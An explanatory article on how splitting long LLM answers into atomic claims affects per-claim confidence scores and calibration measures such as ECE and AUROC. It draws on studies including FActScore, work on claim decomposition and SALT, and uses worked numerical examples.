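# How splitting text into atomic claims distorts per-claim confidence estimates

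## How per-claim confidence is produced and tested

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often mixes true and false statements in an answer several paragraphs long. Per-claim confidence estimation gives each statement a number between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that the statement is true. Before the numbers can be assigned, a second program, usually another language model, rewrites the answer as short sentences called atomic claims, each meant to contain one fact that a reader could check separately. Researchers call this step decomposition and the program that performs it the decomposer.

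Researchers compare each claim's confidence score with a fact-check verdict. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims it rates at 0.8 are true, and likewise at every other level. Two decomposers can split the same answer into different lists of claims, so both the confidence scores and the measured accuracy depend partly on the decomposer.

### Why one number for the whole answer is ambiguous

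A single confidence score is enough for a short answer. If the answer is "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that it is right. But a long answer can be partly right, so the same score could mean either a 90% chance that the whole answer is correct or certainty that 90% of it is correct, as Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*. If an answer contains ten claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, the expected share of true claims is 90%, but the chance that all ten are true is only about 35% (0.9^10).

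Huang and colleagues replaced the single number with a distribution, which gives one probability that the answer is fully correct, another that it is four-fifths correct, and so on. This makes the meaning of the score clear but doesn't show where the errors are. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response with four claims, three of them correct. A reader who knows only that the response scored 0.7 cannot tell which sentence to trust.

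An answer-level score can also hide errors in the confidence given to individual claims. Suppose an answer has two claims, a false one rated 0.9 and a true one rated 0.1. The average confidence is 0.5 and half the claims are true, so confidence matches accuracy exactly at the answer level, although both claim ratings are badly wrong. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compares the two levels on real answers. For biographies written by Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 5.6 percentage points at the answer level and 10.0 points at the claim level, with the same scoring method.

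### From answer to list of claims

The usual procedure has five steps. The model generates an answer; a decomposer splits it into claims; a scoring method gives each claim a confidence; a fact-checking step, the verifier, gives each claim a label, true or false; and the researcher compares confidences with labels. The splitting recipe comes largely from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who wanted to grade biographies written by chatbots and found the sentence too coarse a unit. ChatGPT packed 4.4 facts into an average sentence, and about 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Their unit was the "atomic fact", a short sentence conveying one piece of information. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, drafted the list of facts, human annotators revised it, and other annotators checked each fact against English Wikipedia. The score of an answer $y$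 is the share of its facts that have support:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

Here $A_y$ is the list of atomic facts and $C$ is the knowledge source. A model's FActScore is the average of this value over the prompts it answers. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%. The formula assumes that whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself.

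Min and colleagues built FActScore to measure factual precision, the share of a model's statements that are correct. They did not include confidence estimates or study whether the model could tell its correct statements from its wrong ones. Calibration researchers adopted the list of facts and added a confidence for each one. They also kept the equal weights, since the standard calibration measures count every claim once.

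The instruction to write one fact per sentence leaves the decomposer a good deal of room. Consider an invented sentence about an invented chemist:

> Mara Lindqvist, a Swedish chemist, was probably born in Uppsala and won the Berg Medal in 1998.

Two reasonable decompositions are these:

| Three claims | Five claims |
|---|---|
| Mara Lindqvist was a Swedish chemist. | Mara Lindqvist was Swedish. |
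| Mara Lindqvist was probably born in Uppsala. | Mara Lindqvist was a chemist. |
| Mara Lindqvist won the Berg Medal in 1998. | Mara Lindqvist was probably born in Uppsala. |
| | Mara Lindqvist won the Berg Medal. |
| | Mara Lindqvist won the Berg Medal in 1998. |

The shorter list follows the phrases of the sentence. The longer one separates nationality from profession and the medal from its year. The year makes no sense without the medal, so the last claim has to repeat the one before it. Both lists contain the same information as the sentence. Researchers disagree about how small an "atomic" claim has to be, and claim counts vary accordingly. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) ran several decomposers over the same biographies and got between 20 and 42 claims per biography that the original sentences supported.

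### Four kinds of confidence score

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one as it goes. Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LITCAB*, made these token probabilities into a confidence by taking their geometric mean over the $L$ tokens that express a claim:

$$p = \left( \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right)^{1/L}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ the text already written. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 multiply to 0.36, and the cube root is 0.71. Without the root, long claims would score low merely for being long. The decomposer's wording is not the model's own, so the method also has to find the stretch of the answer from which a claim came. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo point to the passage and then took the sentence that matched it best, which means that several claims can share one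 score.

A second approach is to ask the model whether the claim is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model propose an answer, then asked it whether that answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to the word "True". They called this P(True) and tested it on short tasks such as trivia, arithmetic and small programs. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* applies the method to single claims in three ways: showing the model the claim alone, showing it the claim with its topic, and asking it for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a true-or-false verdict. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes training a model to break its reasoning into claims and state a confidence for each before it answers.

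Sampling consistency needs no access to the model's internal probabilities. The researcher gives the model the same prompt many times and counts how many of the new answers support the claim:

$$\text{Conf}(c, K) = \frac{|K_s|}{|K|}$$

where $K$ is the set of new answers and $K_s$ the subset that supports claim $c$. If 14 of 20 answers support it, the confidence is 0.7. A judge model decides on support, usually by testing for entailment, the relation in which the truth of one text guarantees the truth of another. An answer that never mentions the matter counts against the claim just as a contradiction does. One variant leaves the silent answers out: if, of the six that gave no support, two contradicted the claim and four omitted it, the confidence becomes 14 out of 16, or 0.875. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model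 Outputs*, used the judge's probability of entailment in place of a yes or no. Across ten pairings of model and dataset, this simple score separated true claims from false ones best or within a hair of best, against much more elaborate rivals.

The last kind of score comes from questions. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had a model write questions to which a claim would be the answer, such as "Where was Mara Lindqvist born?" The original model then answered each question three times. They grouped the three answers and the original claim by meaning and computed the entropy of the groups,

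$$SE = -\sum_{c} P(c) \log P(c)$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Four answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0; three against one give about 0.56, using natural logarithms. High entropy means low confidence, so the result needs converting to a scale from 0 to 1 before anyone can test its calibration.

A separate question can expose an error that whole biographies repeat when they are sampled again. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, observed that a model which gets a person's profession wrong early in a biography tends to write the rest to fit. New samples of the whole biography may then agree on the same false story, while a bare question about the profession draws conflicting answers. Evidence on how well the method works is mixed. On 150 claims from GPT-4 biographies, Farquhar and colleagues found that it beat asking the model directly, but Bouchard and colleagues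 found it the weakest family of methods at claim level. Bouchard and colleagues note that Farquhar's units each held several atomic claims, and that many of their own smaller claims did not turn into good questions, so the granularity of the split may account for part of the difference.

Some systems combine different kinds of confidence score. Abbasli and colleagues take a weighted average of a claim's frequency across samples and a second score, based on either the model's stated confidence or its token probabilities. They tune the weights for each model where they have the data to do so.

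### The passage, the claim and the label

A confidently scored claim can be labeled "false" even if the model was not overconfident. The extracted claim may differ from what the passage says, and the verifier's verdict may be wrong about either one.

Wanner and colleagues show how a claim can differ from what its passage says, using the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." A poor decomposition of it includes the claim that Babbage was an engineer. A verifier might well label that claim true, since Babbage did design machines, but the sentence never asserted it. The sentence does assert that he was French, which is false. A score like FActScore measures only whether claims are true, not whether the passage asserts them. According to Wanner and colleagues, such scores attribute errors to the model that wrote the text when those errors may come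 from the decomposition.

Decomposition can also remove a hedge, so that the label applies to a stronger claim than the model made. If a decomposer turns "was probably born in Uppsala" in the Lindqvist sentence into "Mara Lindqvist was born in Uppsala", and the reference source gives Stockholm, the extracted claim is correctly labeled false. Token probabilities come from the passage's original wording, including "probably", while sampling consistency and direct questioning are applied to the rewritten claim, which is always the one labeled.

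A claim's label depends on the source it is checked against. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts marked unsupported in biographies from Perplexity AI, a chatbot with web search, and attributed 10% of them to annotation error. In one case, the annotators had looked for a man's job at a newspaper on his own Wikipedia page, which didn't mention it, though the newspaper's page did. Their automatic verifier closely reproduced a model's overall score, but they warn that it is less reliable on individual facts. Such errors matter little for an average over thousands of facts, since wrong verdicts in both directions partly cancel. A calibration test pairs each confidence estimate with its own label, so the errors don't cancel in this way.

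Verifiers also return more than two verdicts, so researchers have to decide which ones count as true. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the verifier chooses among supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual, and only "supported" counts as true. FActScore's annotators could also label facts irrelevant, and those facts stay in the denominator. For ChatGPT, 50.0% of the total was supported, 27.5% not supported and 8.3% irrelevant, and the rest were refusals. Excluding refusals gives the published score of 58.3% (50.0 out of 85.8). Excluding irrelevant facts too would raise it to about 64.5%, so the confidences on the remaining claims would have to match an accuracy six points higher, although neither the text nor those confidences had changed.

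### Comparing confidence with labels

With a confidence and a label for every claim, calibration has an exact definition. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* calls a model calibrated at the atomic level if its claims meet a condition that, for a claim $c$ with label $y$ (1 for true, 0 for false), comes to this:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid f(c) = \beta) = \beta \quad \text{for every } \beta \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

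where $f(c)$ is the confidence that the scoring method gives to the claim. In words: of all claims that receive confidence 0.7, 70% are true, and the same holds for every other value. The condition concerns a pool of claims from many answers. An answer that yields fifty claims therefore has five times the influence of one that yields ten.

Real scores never satisfy the condition exactly, and the usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts claims into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of true claims in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of claims in it:

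$$ECE = \sum_{i=1}^{K} P(i) \cdot |o_i - e_i|$$

with $K$ now the number of bins, $P(i)$ the fraction of claims in bin $i$, $o_i$ the share that are true and $e_i$ the mean confidence. Take ten made-up claims:

| Confidence | True | False | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.12. ECE figures from different papers are not always comparable because papers bin predictions differently. Liu and colleagues divide the confidence scale into ten equal intervals, whereas Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions into each of ten bins.

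The other common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The ten claims above make 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one true and one false claim. The true claim scores higher in 9 pairs, the two tie in 12, and the false claim scores higher in 3, so the AUROC is (9 + 12/2) / 24 = 0.625.

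A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Subtracting 0.5 from every confidence in the table does not change the order of the claims, so the AUROC stays at 0.625, but the ECE rises to 0.38. Giving all ten claims a confidence of 0.6, the overall share of true ones, lowers the ECE to zero and the AUROC to 0.5. The score is then perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish true claims from false ones. In a real experiment, Abbasli and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve from raw scores to probabilities, to whole-answer scores from the model Mistral-7B on trivia questions. The ECE fell from 0.044 to 0.010, while the AUROC stayed at 0.621.

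For claims in long answers, Bouchard and colleagues report that the best confidence score in each of their ten settings had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80, while the ECE of most scores was rarely below 0.1. Such scores are good enough to sort claims into more and less doubtful, but they are a poor guide to the probability that a given claim is true. Gemini-2.5-Flash produced both the claims and the labels behind these figures.

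## How finely the text is split

When a decomposer splits text into one fact per line, what it counts as one fact determines the granularity of the test, or how much information each scored unit holds. Larger units contain more chances for error, so fewer of them are fully true. If the confidence scores don't fall by the same amount, a model with accurate confidence in each separate fact will look overconfident.

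### Why "atomic" has no agreed stopping point

The statement that Alfred Hitchcock died on April 29, 1980, in Bel-Air, California, could count as one claim about his death or as two, one for the date and one for the place. The date also divides into month, day and year, and the place into city and state, and any of these could be wrong while the rest are right. Wanner and colleagues ran six decomposers on a longer GPT-4 sentence that contains this statement. None divided the date or the place into smaller parts, and none produced the bare claim that Hitchcock had died.

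One principled rule for when to stop splitting draws on the philosopher Bertrand Russell, for whom an atomic fact is a property of one thing or a relation between things. It also uses neo-Davidsonian semantics, an idea from linguistics that treats events as things too. On this analysis, "Lindqvist won the Berg Medal in 1998" describes an event of winning and links it to Lindqvist as the winner, the Berg Medal as the prize and 1998 as the date. Under this rule, each claim should state one property, or one relation between two things.

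This rule doesn't require claims to be independent of one another. Ludwig Wittgenstein's similar theory did, and colors were a problem for it. "The patch is red" and "the patch is green" look as simple as a statement can be, yet if one is true, the other must be false. Even the smallest claims from a sentence can therefore depend on one another.

Splitting text too finely can produce claims that are too small to be useful, and it can also lose meaning. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first problem by dividing the claim that *The String* is a collection of poetry into three smaller claims, the first of which is "String exists".

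The prompts that researchers use are inconsistent about where to stop splitting. The one that Bouchard and colleagues adapted specifies that each piece should contain a single independent fact, but its first worked example lists three claims about the astronaut Michael Collins, the third of which contains the other two: that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969.

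Worked examples appear to influence a decomposer more than instructions do. Wanner and colleagues compared a prompt containing an instruction to split each sentence as much as possible with FActScore's prompt, which contains an instruction to list independent facts. With the same examples in both prompts, the model wrote 32.9 and 32.6 claims per biography, respectively. When they kept a similar instruction but rewrote the example answers to follow Russell's rule, the count rose to 43.5.

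### Six decomposers on the same biographies

These counts come from an experiment in which Wanner and colleagues changed only the decomposer. They used the biographies that Min and colleagues had released with FActScore, in which 12 language models each wrote about 500 people. They split each biography in six ways and ran the same verifier on every list of claims.

Four of the decomposers are prompts for a language model: FActScore's own, the "as much as possible" version, the Russell-style one, and one from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims. The fifth gives the model a grammatical analysis of the sentence along with the text. The sixth uses PredPatt, a program that extracts each predicate and its arguments from such an analysis. A language model then turns these fragments into sentences.

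To compare them, the researchers devised DecompScore, the average number of supported claims per biography. A language model checks whether each claim is supported by the sentence it came from, whereas FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia. Because DecompScore is a count rather than a percentage, splitting the text more finely raises the score as long as the claims stay faithful to the text. Repetition also raises it, because the formula doesn't subtract claims that restate others.

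| Decomposer | Claims per biography | DecompScore | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell-style examples | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% |
| "As much as possible" prompt | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% |
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% |

The same texts score anywhere from 24.1% to 35.3%, depending on the method used to split them. PredPatt accounts for most of that range, more because it produced bad claims than because of how finely it split the text. Only 86% of its claims were supported by the original sentence, and it turned a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree." Without PredPatt, the range shrinks to 2.3 percentage points. The finest split has more than twice as many claims as the coarsest, but the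 texts score 33.0% with both.

That agreement is partly a result of averaging over 12 models. Moving from the WiCE prompt to the Russell-style one raised the scores of seven models and lowered those of five. GPT-4's score fell from 54.8% to 51.1% and ChatGPT's from 51.4% to 48.2%, while the score of Alpaca 13B, a much weaker model, rose from 35.1% to 38.9%.

Finer splitting can raise accuracy, because the true parts of a partly false claim then count as true, but it can also lower accuracy, because each false part counts separately. Suppose a text yields one true claim and one merged claim, which joins several facts that could be true or false separately. If the merged claim contains three facts, all false, accuracy is 1/2 before the split and 1/4 after it. The net effect depends on which claims contain the errors and on how the verifier handles claims of different sizes.

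Wanner and colleagues measured accuracy but collected no confidence scores, so any effect on calibration is an inference, though a fairly direct one. Even excluding PredPatt, the share of supported claims in GPT-4's biographies ranged from 51.1% to 56.1% across splitting methods. Confidence scores averaging 0.56 would match the higher figure but exceed the lower one by five points, unless the change in the claims' wording also changed the scores.

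### How merging makes calibrated facts look overconfident

Suppose the model writes that Mara Lindqvist, the invented chemist, was a Swedish chemist born in Uppsala. Let its confidence be 0.9 that she was Swedish, 0.8 that she was a chemist and 0.6 that she was born in Uppsala, and let all three numbers be well calibrated. If the decomposer keeps the sentence whole, the claim is true only when every part is. For independent facts the probability of that is

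$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.432$$

The facts are unlikely to be independent, since people born in Uppsala are mostly Swedish. Whatever the dependence, though, the probability has limits. The claim cannot be more likely than its least likely part, which caps it at 0.6. The chances of error are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so the probability that at least one part is wrong is at most their sum, 0.7, which leaves at least 0.3. For $n$ facts with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the general rule is

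$$\max\left(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i - (n-1)\right) \ \le\ P(\text{all true}) \ \le\ \min_i p_i$$

Now take the token-based score described earlier, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Assume for simplicity that each fact takes up the same number of tokens and that the score for each fact alone equals its calibrated confidence. The score of the merged claim is then the geometric mean of the three confidences:

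$$(0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.6)^{1/3} = 0.756$$

The sentence's confidence of 0.756 exceeds its true probability by 0.324 if its three facts are independent, and by at least 0.156 even if they are not. If a researcher scored 1,000 such sentences whole, and their facts were independent, 432 would be true, giving an ECE of 0.324. If the researcher split the same sentences into 3,000 claims, 900 of the 1,000 claims at confidence 0.9 would be true, as would 800 of those at 0.8 and 600 of those at 0.6, giving an ECE of zero.

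Other numbers give the same direction of error, because a geometric mean never falls below the smallest value in it:

$$P(\text{all true}) \ \le\ \min_i p_i \ \le\ \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

The two ends are equal only if all the facts have the same confidence and are always true or false together. Differences in length don't make them equal. If the birthplace takes up a fifth of the tokens and the other two facts take up two fifths each, the score rises to 0.79 because the doubtful birthplace carries less weight.

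Leaving out the root would bring the score back to 0.432 in this idealized case, but in real text it would again penalize claims for their length.

Sampling consistency should, in principle, work better here. If 18 of 20 new answers support the nationality, 16 the profession and 12 the birthplace, then between 6 and 12 support all three. A judge that requires full support would give the merged claim a confidence between 0.3 and 0.6, so confidence would fall along with accuracy.

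### Claims and sentences in the same answers

Bouchard and colleagues measured confidence for both sentences and claims. Five models (Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4-Maverick-17B) answered two sets of prompts. One set asked for the 500 FActScore biographies, and the other asked for facts about 400 topics, 100 each from chemical elements, scientific laws, human nerves and mountains. For each prompt, each model wrote the answer to be tested and ten re-samples. The researchers split the answers into sentences with ordinary text-processing software and into claims with Gemini-2.5-Flash, which gave about five claims per sentence.

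The same grader then compared each unit with the relevant Wikipedia article, with instructions to reject any unit containing information missing from the article, so one unsupported detail was enough to fail a whole sentence. In the biographies by Gemini-2.5-Flash, 72.3% of claims passed but only 46.2% of sentences did. Across the ten model-dataset pairs, the gap ranged from 16 to 30 percentage points.

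If each sentence held five independent claims, each true with probability 0.723, about 20% of sentences would be fully correct. The observed 46.2% is much higher, which suggests that errors cluster, with some sentences entirely right and others wrong in several places. Nested claims like those about Michael Collins would add to the clustering, since one error makes several of them false.

How confidence responded depended on the score. These are the results for the biographies by Gemini-2.5-Flash:

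| Confidence score | AUROC, claims | AUROC, sentences | ECE, claims | ECE, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-samples entail the unit | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Re-samples do not contradict the unit | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Model states its confidence | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Answers to a question about the unit match exactly | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.10 |

Entailment, the best score overall, worked better for claims than for sentences on both measures, for all five models and both datasets, although the difference in ECE was small (0.01 to 0.06). The best consistency-based score for claims also beat the best one for sentences in every setting, by roughly 0.05 to 0.12 in AUROC.

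The two middle rows look like the merged-claim effect in real data. From claims to sentences, accuracy fell by 26 points and the ECE of the model's stated confidence rose by 24 points. If all the calibration error was overconfidence, the average stated confidence was about 0.93 for claims and 0.91 for sentences, so the model was nearly as sure of five facts together as of one. This is an inference, because the published figures don't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident, but the non-contradiction score fits the same pattern.

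The last row reverses the result. Its question-based score is the share of answers that match the first one word for word. Answers rarely match exactly even when they agree in meaning, so the score is probably low. A low score is closer to the accuracy of sentences, fewer than half of which are correct, than to the accuracy of claims.

The Brier score is a reason not to put much weight on that ECE of 0.10. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the label (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. Exact match scored 0.25 on sentences, the same as assigning 0.5 to every sentence would score.

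The Brier score also allows a fairer comparison between the two levels, because a constant guess provides a baseline for each. Giving every claim a confidence of 0.723 yields a Brier score of 0.20, and the entailment score did slightly better, at 0.18. Giving every sentence a confidence of 0.462 yields 0.25, and the entailment score did slightly worse, at 0.26. The higher accuracy of claims therefore does not fully explain their advantage.

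The comparison is imperfect because the two levels don't cover the same content. Bouchard and colleagues removed subjective claims, such as judgments of someone's importance, because no source can settle them. They kept all sentences, reasoning that a sentence often mixes objective and subjective parts. A sentence could therefore fail because of a subjective phrase that was left out of the claim-level test.

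The reported counts suggest that the filter for objective claims removed about a quarter of the claims in Llama-4's biographies, leaving 7,972 of about 10,800. It removed only about 3% for the science and geography questions, yet 73.4% of Llama-4's claims on those questions passed, compared with 54.1% of its sentences. The filter may widen the gap in biographies, but it cannot explain most of it. Graders also agree less on sentences than on claims.

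### A benchmark where larger units ranked better

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) reports the opposite result on ranking, without using a decomposer or a fact-checker. Its benchmark, SALT, consists of computer-generated problems that each have one correct long answer. The six main tasks are multiplying matrices, forming Kronecker products (another matrix operation), predicting the output of Python functions, making logical deductions, writing the complement of a DNA sequence, and listing all words of a given category in a passage. Together they contain about 55,000 atoms, the smallest parts with their own meaning, such as one number in a matrix. A line is a larger group of atoms, such as a row of the matrix. An atom or line counts as correct only if it exactly matches the right answer at the same position.

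Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models. They computed confidence mainly from token probabilities, combined over each unit in several ways, and also tried asking models to state their confidence, which worked less well. When they pooled units from all answers to a task, AUROC was significantly higher for lines than for atoms. Within single answers, many models had atom-level AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. Fewer models completed the two further tasks, and the results were mixed. On the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, AUROC was generally higher for coarser units too, while a maze task was hard at both levels.

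Calibration changed much less between the two levels. An appendix reports a slightly lower average ECE for atoms, with a significant difference in only two of the six tasks, DNA and word lists. Taken alone, this seems to conflict with the merged-claim calculation, under which a token-based score should look far more overconfident on lines.

The way the researchers computed ECE probably explains it. Many token-based scores don't lie between 0 and 1, so they first converted them to that range. The conversion that gave the lowest ECE sorts scores into bins on a training set and replaces each score with the share of correct units in its bin. If lines with a raw score of 0.756 are correct 43.2% of the time, the conversion turns 0.756 into 0.432. By the time ECE is computed, the conversion has already removed the overconfidence that merging creates.

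The ranking result is harder to explain, but the tasks partly explain it. In the DNA task, a model that skips one letter shifts every later letter by one place. After that, individual letters match the answer only by coincidence, so no confidence score could distinguish the matching letters from the rest. But a long stretch of such letters is almost certainly wrong as a whole, which a score could detect. Amit and colleagues tried realigning the answers and found that this changed the results on certain tasks.

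The way a score combines its tokens' probabilities also matters. In their comparison, the sum of the log probabilities ranked units best. This sum orders units the same way as the plain product without the root. A single low-probability token lowers that product however many high-probability tokens surround it, so the score is well suited to finding units in which everything has to be right.

| | Bouchard and colleagues | Amit and colleagues |
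|---|---|---|
| Text | Biographies, science and geography | Matrices, code output, logic, DNA, word lists |
| Small unit | Claim rewritten by a language model | Piece of the original output |
| Large unit | Sentence | Line, such as a matrix row |
| Main confidence scores | Agreement among re-samples | Token probabilities |
| Label | Language model compares with Wikipedia | Exact match with the known answer |
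| Better ranking | Small units, for most scores | Large units |
| Calibration | Usually better for small units | Similar, after conversion of the scores |

The two studies have almost no scoring methods in common. Bouchard and colleagues didn't test token probabilities on claims and sentences, and Amit and colleagues didn't test re-sampling. Both studies include stated confidence, but not as the main method. The difference in ranking could therefore come from the scoring methods, the kind of text or the labels, and the published results aren't enough to separate these causes.

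For factual prose with a sampling-based score, the evidence favors claims over sentences, but it doesn't support a general rule that smaller units are easier to rank. It is safer to conclude that a confidence scale that fits claims will not fit sentences without refitting, because accuracy drops sharply as units grow. To isolate the effect of unit size, a researcher would have to apply both kinds of score to the same prose, split at several levels, including some between the single fact and the sentence.

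### Choosing the level case by case

Splitting text more finely also takes more computation. In experiments by Bouchard and colleagues, computing the entailment score took about 250 comparisons per prompt for claims and 50 for sentences. Some researchers have therefore tried to adjust how finely they split to suit the verifier or the text.

Lu and colleagues did the first. They define the atomicity of a claim as

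$$\text{atomicity} = \log_2(\text{number of atomic facts in the claim})$$

so a single fact has atomicity 0, two facts have 1 and four have 2. Starting from the human-written atomic facts in FActScore, they joined claims in pairs, then joined the pairs, and so on up to 16 facts. They also split the single facts once more, into partly trivial pieces to which they assigned atomicity −1. Verifiers built from three language models then judged claims at each level, with retrieved evidence, with worked examples or with no help.

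Their measure of confidence was the absolute difference between the probabilities that the verifier gives to "True" and "False":

$$\text{Conf} = |P(\text{True}) - P(\text{False})|$$

The best level of splitting varied by model. With retrieved evidence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was most confident on single facts, a 7-billion-parameter Llama on pairs, and a fine-tuned T5 model on groups of four, so smaller claims are not always easier to verify. Splitting also creates more chances for a wrong verdict. If a verifier has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each true fact, it will reject at least one part of a true four-fact claim about 19% of the time.

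This is the verifier's confidence, not that of the model that wrote the text. If a verifier gives a claim a 5% chance of being true and a 95% chance of being false, its confidence is 0.9, whereas a good per-claim confidence for the same claim would be close to 0.05. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test whether the writing model is calibrated, but it implies that the labels in a calibration test depend on how well the size of the claims suits the verifier.

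Lu and colleagues then trained a small program that decides, claim by claim, whether to split further, with any rise in the verifier's confidence as its reward. For claims of two or four facts, confidence rose by 0.07 on average over existing decomposition prompts. Accuracy rose by 0.12 on text from Perplexity AI, but on ChatGPT's text confidence could rise while accuracy fell. For four-fact claims checked with retrieved evidence, the new method had a confidence of 0.644 and an accuracy of 0.652, compared with 0.616 and 0.844 for FActScore's prompt. The researchers attribute such cases to verifiers too weak for the harder claims.

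*AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts the split to the text. A model writes five answers to a prompt, and an entailment model compares each sentence of the first answer with the other four. It estimates the probabilities that the other answers entail the sentence, contradict it or do neither, which is called neutral. If neutral is not the most likely result, the sentence stays whole. If neutral is the most likely but the probabilities of entailment and contradiction differ by more than 0.1, a decomposer splits the sentence into atomic facts. If they differ by 0.1 or less, the method treats the sentence as irrelevant and gives it no score. For example, a sentence with made-up average probabilities of 0.60 neutral, 0.30 entailment and 0.10 contradiction would be split, while one with 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 would be skipped.

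The method took about 60% less time than splitting every sentence. Luo and colleagues judged its quality by how strongly an answer's overall uncertainty correlated with the answer's FActScore. For biographies by GPT-4.1-mini, the strength of this correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.57 for a rival that splits everything and 0.55 for its sentence-level version. Part of the gain came from a separate step that groups units by topic and gives the main topics more weight. The strength fell to 0.68 without that step and to 0.51 without the adaptive splitting.

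None of these figures measures per-claim calibration, and the skipping rule is a problem for anyone who wants a confidence score for every statement. The researchers report that 40% to 70% of sentences were neutral and that they split only 30% to 50% of those, which left roughly a fifth to a half of all sentences without a score. An invented detail that appears in only one of the five answers is likely to be skipped, because the other answers neither support nor contradict it. Basic sampling consistency would give that detail a low confidence score and so warn the reader.

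## Trivial, repeated and missing claims

Calibration measures average over the claims the decomposer produces, counting each claim once. A decomposer that produces three claims about a person's birthplace and one about her research gives the birthplace three times the weight. It can therefore change a model's measured calibration by adding claims that nobody would doubt, repeating claims, or leaving some out, even if the answer and the model's confidence in each substantive claim stay the same.

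### How trivial claims improve the scores

A trivial claim, such as "Mara Lindqvist is a person," is almost certain to be true and gives the reader little information. Suppose one decomposer extracts ten substantive claims from an answer, each with confidence 0.8, and half of them are true. A second decomposer extracts the same ten claims and ten trivial ones, which are all true and have confidence 1.0.

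| | Ten substantive claims | With ten trivial claims |
|---|---|---|
| Share true | 50% | 75% |
| Mean confidence | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| ECE | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The substantive claims still have a gap of 0.30 between confidence and accuracy, but they now make up only half of the list, so the ECE falls to 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. The 15 true claims and 5 false ones make 75 pairs for the AUROC. The trivial claims have higher confidence than the false ones in all 50 of their pairs, and the true substantive claims tie with the false ones in the other 25, so the AUROC is (50 + 12.5) / 75 = 0.83. Both scores improve without any change in the model's knowledge, and its confidence still cannot separate true substantive claims from false ones. With forty trivial claims instead of ten, the ECE would be 0.06 and the AUROC 0.94.

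Trivial claims can hide miscalibration even when their own confidence is wrong. If the ten trivial claims also had confidence 0.8, all twenty claims would fall into one bin with 75% of them true, and the ECE would be only 0.05. Underconfidence in the trivial claims would nearly cancel overconfidence in the others. The AUROC would stay at 0.5.

Common decomposers produce such claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found "3.2 is a number" in the output of SAFE, which uses FActScore's splitting prompt and checks the claims with Google Search. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, found "12 Feb. 2025 is a date" among claims from FActScore's prompt. With the same small Llama model, FActScore's prompt produced an average of 10.8 claims per sentence of Perplexity AI text, and VeriScore's produced 2.5. When human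 raters judged whether the claims from each sentence were free of overlap, FActScore's prompt scored close to zero.

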